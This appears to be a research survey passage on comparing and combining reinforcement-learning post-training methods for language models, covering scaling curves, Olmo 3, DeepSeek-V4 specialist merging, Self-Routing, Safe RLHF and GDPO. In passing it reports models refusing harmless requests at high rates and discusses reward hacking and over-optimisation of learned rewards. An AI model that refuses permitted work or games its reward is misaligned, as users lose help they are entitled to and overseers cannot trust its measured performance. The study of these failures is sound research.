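An algorithm can lead at the end of a short run because it learns faster, and still lose to a slower one that keeps improving. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate the two by fitting a curve to the pass rate *R* after an amount of computation *C*:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

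Here *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the final level that training approaches. *C*_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 0.20 and both have *B* = 2. The first has a final level of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU hours, while the second has a final level of 0.60 and needs 3,000 hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours, the first leads by 0.35 to 0.24. After 10,000 hours, the second leads by 0.57 to 0.50. A developer with a large budget who compared them only at 1,000 hours would pick the wrong method.

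Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to measure how performance changes with training compute, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They first changed one design choice at a time in a GRPO-like baseline. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time.

| Choice | Effect on final level | Effect on speed |
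|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher in the baseline | CISPO faster than DAPO in ScaleRL |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 in the baseline | Not the main effect |
| How to normalise advantages | Little | Little |
| Sending new weights to the generators after every update | Little | Much faster |
| Larger batches or longer responses | Higher | Slower at first |
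| 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt, same total | Little | Little |

In ScaleRL, going back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance, and most of the other reversals also mainly affected speed. The benefit of a loss function therefore depends on the rest of the system. Higher precision reduces the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software, and GRPO-style losses are sensitive to this mismatch. Comparing losses at low precision therefore partly tests how well each one tolerates numerical errors.

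The studies disagree about CISPO. Khatri and colleagues chose it for their recipe, and it worked well in a training run of 100,000 GPU hours. In Li's experiments it scored 0.2% and 5.2%, far below the untrained models. However, Li's runs clipped 73% to 85% of the ratios and produced invalid values for the KL divergence, which suggests a fault in the code or settings, so Li's scores alone are not a good reason to reject the algorithm.

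*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that performance usually plateaus only late in training, after more computation than most training budgets allow. Before that, performance grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation. In mathematics, predictions from both this logarithmic rule and the full curve, which includes the plateau, were reliable up to about twice the computation used to fit them. They were less reliable in coding and planning.

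The curve may be wrong for tone and helpfulness, because it describes a pass rate that rises towards a limit. Over-optimising a learned reward can make quality fall again, and a faster algorithm might then reach that decline sooner.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires the same amount of tuning for each method. Suppose two methods are equally good, their settings don't affect the score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 27 runs will then score about 4 points higher than a typical run, and the best of three about 1.7 points higher. A researcher who tries 27 settings for a new method and three for the baseline would, on average, report a false lead of more than 2 points. Running the winning settings again with new seeds removes this bias.

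Equal budgets can still favour some methods. For PPO, Spangher and colleagues varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature, but not λ or the batch size. Larger batches were among the changes that improved PPO's results in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, so PPO's low rank in Spangher and colleagues' comparison may partly reflect which settings they varied.

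Researchers should also give each method equal computation or report results at several compute budgets. Li's GRPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters took 2.8 GPU hours each, and the DPO runs took 0.33. A developer could have used the GPU time of one GRPO run to try eight DPO settings or generate fresh preference pairs.

If the standard deviation across runs is 2 points, it takes about 17 runs per method to detect a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time. That is too many for large experiments. Khatri and colleagues repeated their recipe three times and found that the fitted final level varied by about 0.02, which they used as the margin of error for all their comparisons. This is a reasonable compromise, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and a less stable algorithm could vary more. Researchers who test many variants also need to correct for the number of tests,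 including any they don't report.

### Comparisons on safety

Very few controlled comparisons of algorithms use safety tasks. Neither Li nor Khatri and colleagues trained on any. Spangher and colleagues included helpfulness and harmlessness data in their benchmark but reported one combined win rate for them, so a model could score well by being helpful while refusing badly. Xu and colleagues (2024) scored safety and helpfulness separately, but compared only PPO and versions of DPO.

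*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compares GRPO with three variants, GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, on the safety of reasoning models. It treats the variants as general remedies for groups in which every response earns the same reward. None lowered the average safety error below GRPO's, which suggests that a fix for uniform groups in mathematics may not make a model safer. The paper's own method restores the training signal that uniform groups lack and handles safety and usefulness separately. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reduced the safety error from 16.1% to 6.3% and refusals of harmless requests from 25.6% to 0.4%. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the size of this improvement needs independent confirmation.

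The order of the training data may matter as much as the algorithm. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models with DPO on three versions of a dataset, labelled by whether harmless prompts came first, harmful prompts came first or the two alternated. The reported figures appear to be refusal rates. A Llama model refused 29% of harmless prompts after training on the harmless-first version, 28% after the alternating version and 75% after the harmful-first version. For the other four models, the rate varied by about five points at most. Someone comparing two algorithms on that Llama model could easily mistake an effect of data order for a difference between the algorithms.

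## Combining several algorithms and objectives in one model

A chat assistant may have to solve equations, book trips and decline dangerous requests. A program can check the solution to an equation, but only a person or another model can judge whether a refusal was tactful. Developers therefore usually train one model with several methods. They can apply the methods in sequence, train specialist models separately and merge them, or choose a method for each prompt.

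### Olmo 3's three stages

In 2022, InstructGPT used supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO with a reward model. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, uses three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a modified GRPO. Its Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and its Instruct version answers directly. The table gives scores that *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports for the 32-billion-parameter models. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

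| Version and stage | AIME 2025 | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 70.7 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Think, after 750 steps of GRPO | 72.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| Think, after 2,300 steps of GRPO | 78.1 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 8.2 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 23.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 88.9 |
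| Instruct, after GRPO | 57.9 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 89.5 |

DPO raised scores most on open-ended chat, and GRPO raised them most on tasks where a program checks the answer. GRPO also lowered the chat scores of both versions, and for Think it eventually erased DPO's entire chat gain. The safety scores follow no clear pattern. Think's safety score rose by 15 points during the extra GRPO steps, although the GRPO data had no safety category, while Instruct's was highest before DPO and GRPO.

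The DPO stage takes its chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and its rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks before this stage. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The model could gain little more by imitating the chosen answers, but it could still learn from the difference between good and bad ones.

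Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether DPO and GRPO are both necessary after supervised fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with GRPO added and 74.1 with both. These are single-run results, but they suggest that the two gains are mostly additive.

Olmo 3 makes seven changes to the original GRPO:

- It drops groups in which every response earns the same reward.
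- It keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full again.
- It gives every token in the batch equal weight, which removes the length bias.
- It has no KL penalty.
- It raises the upper clipping limit.
- It uses truncated importance sampling to correct for differences between the generation and training software.
- It doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

Olmo 3 drops the KL penalty even though it also trains on chat prompts, where a language model judge scores responses from 0 to 1. Ettinger and colleagues report that dropping the penalty didn't cause over-optimisation. The falling AlpacaEval scores give some reason to doubt this, at least for tone.

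Mixing prompts from different domains seems to protect chat quality somewhat. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained only to follow exact instructions, its instruction score rose but its chat score fell. Training on all the domains together kept both scores high. The mixed run earned less reward in each domain than runs on that domain alone, but did about as well or better on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that mixing reduces reward hacking.

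Another reason to run DPO first is that it takes less compute. DPO makes one pass over stored pairs, whereas the 32-billion-parameter GRPO run needed 20 machines to generate responses and eight to train on them. The training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

### DeepSeek-V4's merged specialists

Training in stages lets each stage have its own data and settings, but a later stage can undo the gains from an earlier one, as Olmo 3's chat scores show. Training on all tasks at once avoids this problem. However, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) points out that joint training makes tasks with different rewards, response lengths and training dynamics share one training run.

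DeepSeek used such a mixed stage for its V3.2 model but dropped it for V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for its own domain. For tasks that no program can check, the model itself grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its grading and its answers.

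DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists into one student by on-policy distillation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here π_Eᵢ is the *i*th specialist and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The specialist for each kind of task supplies the target probabilities, so on mathematics problems the student learns to match the mathematics specialist's probabilities.

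DeepSeek says it merges this way because mixed reinforcement learning and averaging the specialists' weights often make performance worse. It gives no figures comparing the three methods. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging five specialists by the same method and calls the problem a see-saw effect, because improving one domain can harm another.

The student matches each specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A method that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, but DeepSeek found that it gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the teacher gives it 0.8. In a toy model with one parameter, the single-token update is −0.012 nine times in ten and −0.62 otherwise. Comparing the probabilities of both tokens gives the average, −0.073,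 every time.

Storing a specialist's probabilities over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens takes a lot of space. DeepSeek instead stores the output of the specialist's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities from it when training the student. It also sorts the training examples by specialist to limit the memory that the specialists' output layers take up.

Developers can also use merging to add alignment in the narrow sense. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that the company Reflection built by merging an agent specialist with an alignment specialist. The merged model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Without the same figures for other ways of combining the two specialists, it is unclear how much merging contributed to these results.

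### Where merged models generalise poorly

In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested merging on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained specialists with GRPO on three mathematics datasets and distilled them into copies of the starting model. These students nearly matched their specialist teachers on tests like the training data. On harder competition problems, students with several teachers scored an average of 11.2 points below the starting model, and models trained by mixed reinforcement learning scored 15.7 points below it.

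The result supports DeepSeek's preference for merging, but both methods harmed performance. Wang and colleagues counted a test as outside the training data if any of the three specialists fell to 97% of the starting model's score or lower. This rule selects tests on which at least one specialist got worse, so it probably exaggerates the typical loss.

Weak teachers don't fully explain the drop. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is better at these competition problems than the student, but students that learned from it on the same narrow datasets still ended about three points below where they started.

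Merged skills also didn't combine well on tasks that needed both. One student learned coding from one teacher and how to use long documents from another, and improved on tests of each skill. On coding questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Mixed reinforcement learning reached 46% on these questions but slightly lowered the long-document score. Another student, taught coding and tool use, improved from 6.6% to 8.1% on real software repairs, compared with 9.8% for the teacher.

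Drawing 10% of the prompts from a more varied mathematics collection helped. With the larger Qwen model as the teacher, the student then beat its starting level on all five tests. Wang and colleagues also used the starting model as an extra teacher on coding prompts, to preserve what the student already knew. This raised the AIME 2025 score of a student trained on school mathematics by 6.7 points, to just above the starting model's, and lowered its school mathematics score by only 0.2 points.

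How merging compares with mixed reinforcement learning may depend on the task. In a synthetic arithmetic experiment with a tiny model, merging levelled off at 80% to 90% on new combinations of operations, and mixed reinforcement learning eventually overtook it. Distillation has no independent verifier to correct the student where its teachers are wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the balance between tasks for either method or repeat the main training runs.

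None of these tests involved refusals, but the coding result suggests that a student could learn tool use from one teacher and refusals from another, and still carry out a harmful request that appears halfway through a tool task. Developers need to test refusals during tool use directly.

### Self-Routing's choice for each prompt

Even within one domain, a model may solve some problems reliably and others never. *From Rollouts to Recipes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Routing, which uses the model's own attempts to choose an update for each prompt. It samples eight responses, checks them and measures the model's confidence from how varied its next-token probabilities are.

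| Results of the eight attempts | Update |
|---|---|
| Some right, some wrong | GRPO |
| Mostly wrong, low confidence | Self-distillation |
| Mostly right, high confidence | Only a KL penalty, to prevent drift |
| Mostly wrong, high confidence | None |

The categories overlap so that one lucky answer doesn't abruptly switch a prompt from one update to another. A prompt with one right answer in eight counts as 92% "mostly wrong" and 8% "mixed", while one with three in eight counts as 13% and 86%. The method uses these shares and the confidence measure to give each update a probability, then samples one.

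Self-Routing's self-distillation differs from SDPO, which scores the model's fresh responses. Before training, the starting model sees each problem with its correct answer and writes a solution, so Self-Routing needs a known answer for every problem. It later trains the model to imitate these stored solutions, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 61.0 over six benchmarks before training, 66.8 after GRPO, 70.4 after self-distillation and 73.7 after Self-Routing. All three methods lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Self-Routing lowered it the least, from 59.2 to 58.1, while GRPO lowered it to 54.6.

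Most of the benefit comes from routing by success rate. On the four mathematics benchmarks, self-distillation averaged 77.3, routing by success rate alone averaged 79.6, and the full method averaged 80.9. The choice of update also matters much more for problems the model mostly fails than for problems with mixed results. When Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the model mostly failed with low confidence, self-distillation scored 76.9 and GRPO scored 71.8. When they trained only on problems with mixed results, GRPO scored 76.2 and self-distillation scored 75.5.

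The best update for a prompt also changes as the model improves. Self-distillation handled more than half of the prompts early in training, GRPO's share peaked in the middle, and the KL penalty dominated towards the end. By a rough estimate, Self-Routing needed about half as much computation as GRPO, but 45% more than self-distillation alone.

These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics. Oddly, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024 (66.9) than on Math500 (54.4), although AIME is much harder, so the answer checker may have rejected correct answers. The method could extend to refusals if there are labels for which requests to decline, but tone has no correct answer to show the model.

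### Weighted sums and constraints

Choosing a method for each prompt doesn't help when two aims conflict within one response. A full answer to a borderline medical question may be the most helpful one and also the most harmful. The simplest solution is to add the scores for the two aims with fixed weights, but the right weights depend on how the model already behaves.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) sets a limit on harm instead. Labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and developers train a reward model *r* on the first set of labels and a cost model *c* on the second. Training then maximises reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold *d*:

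$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The trainer alternates between updating the policy with PPO and adjusting λ. Each PPO update maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with the weight set by λ, which rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

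Suppose complying with a borderline request has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, refusing has 0 for both, β is 0.1, and the developers want at most 5% compliance. If the reference model complies half the time, λ has to be 1.29. If the reference model complies 90% of the time, the same weight results in 32% compliance, and λ has to rise to 1.51. Developers using a fixed weight would have to find the new value by trial and error.

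A limit on average cost can hide serious failures. If a safe response has a cost of −1 and a dangerous one a cost of 10, a model that gives a dangerous response one time in eleven still has an average cost of zero. The limit also covers only harm that the cost model detects.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the trained model stays within even the limit on average cost. Its method, HC-RLHF, replaces that limit with one that holds with high statistical confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors to Safe RLHF, RAD and SafeDPO. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses rare but serious failures more directly. SafeDPO adapts the constrained objective to training directly on labels, as DPO does.

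### Normalising each reward separately

Group methods have a further problem with several rewards, because the result depends on whether the rewards are added or normalised first. Suppose a model writes four replies to the borderline medical question. One scorer rates helpfulness from 0 to 10, and another gives 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one. GRPO adds the scores and then normalises the totals. GDPO (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalises each score within the group and then adds the results.

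| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but dangerous answer | 8 | 0 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| Safe partial answer | 6 | 1 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| Refusal with a referral | 4 | 1 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| Curt refusal | 2 | 1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

GRPO adds the helpfulness and harmlessness scores before normalising. Because helpfulness varies over a much wider range, harmlessness has little effect on the total, and GRPO reinforces the dangerous answer most. GDPO normalises each score before adding them, which gives both the same spread, so the safe partial answer gets the highest total. GDPO also rescales the totals across the batch, which doesn't change their order within a group.

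Under GRPO, earning an additional reward can leave a reply's advantage unchanged, even when both rewards use the same scale. Suppose a group has two replies, and the first earns neither of two one-point rewards. GRPO gives the second reply an advantage of +1 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it +1 for one and +2 for both, before the rescaling.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction between replies that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of three replies earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every reply an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because its advantages for the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added, although Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

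In tool-use experiments with five runs per method, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The model never learned the format when the rewards were added without dividing by the standard deviation. Olmo 3 also leaves out this division, but it generally scores each prompt with one verifier or judge, so there is less need to balance rewards within a group.

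Changing the reward weights may not be enough to make a model prioritize one objective when another is much easier to satisfy. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correct mathematics answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length made little difference, because the model still learned the easy length rule first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could likewise reward a warm tone only when the model correctly chose whether to comply or decline.

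Overlapping rewards can also dominate the others. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the total. Suppose the rewards for helpfulness and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of −0.4 with the reward for harmlessness. If all three are normalised and weighted equally, helpfulness and thoroughness each have a covariance of 1.4 with the total, but harmlessness has only 0.2, so training would barely improve it.

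*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) makes one reward primary, so that a response that scores poorly on it can't outrank one that scores well, whatever their secondary rewards. In the medical example, GDPO still ranks the dangerous answer above the curt refusal. With harmlessness as the primary reward, the dangerous answer would come last.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising rewards separately still implicitly weights them, and that updates for conflicting aims can still interfere with each other. GDPO's published gains are on tool use, mathematics and programming, and it did no better than GRPO in the earlier safety comparison.
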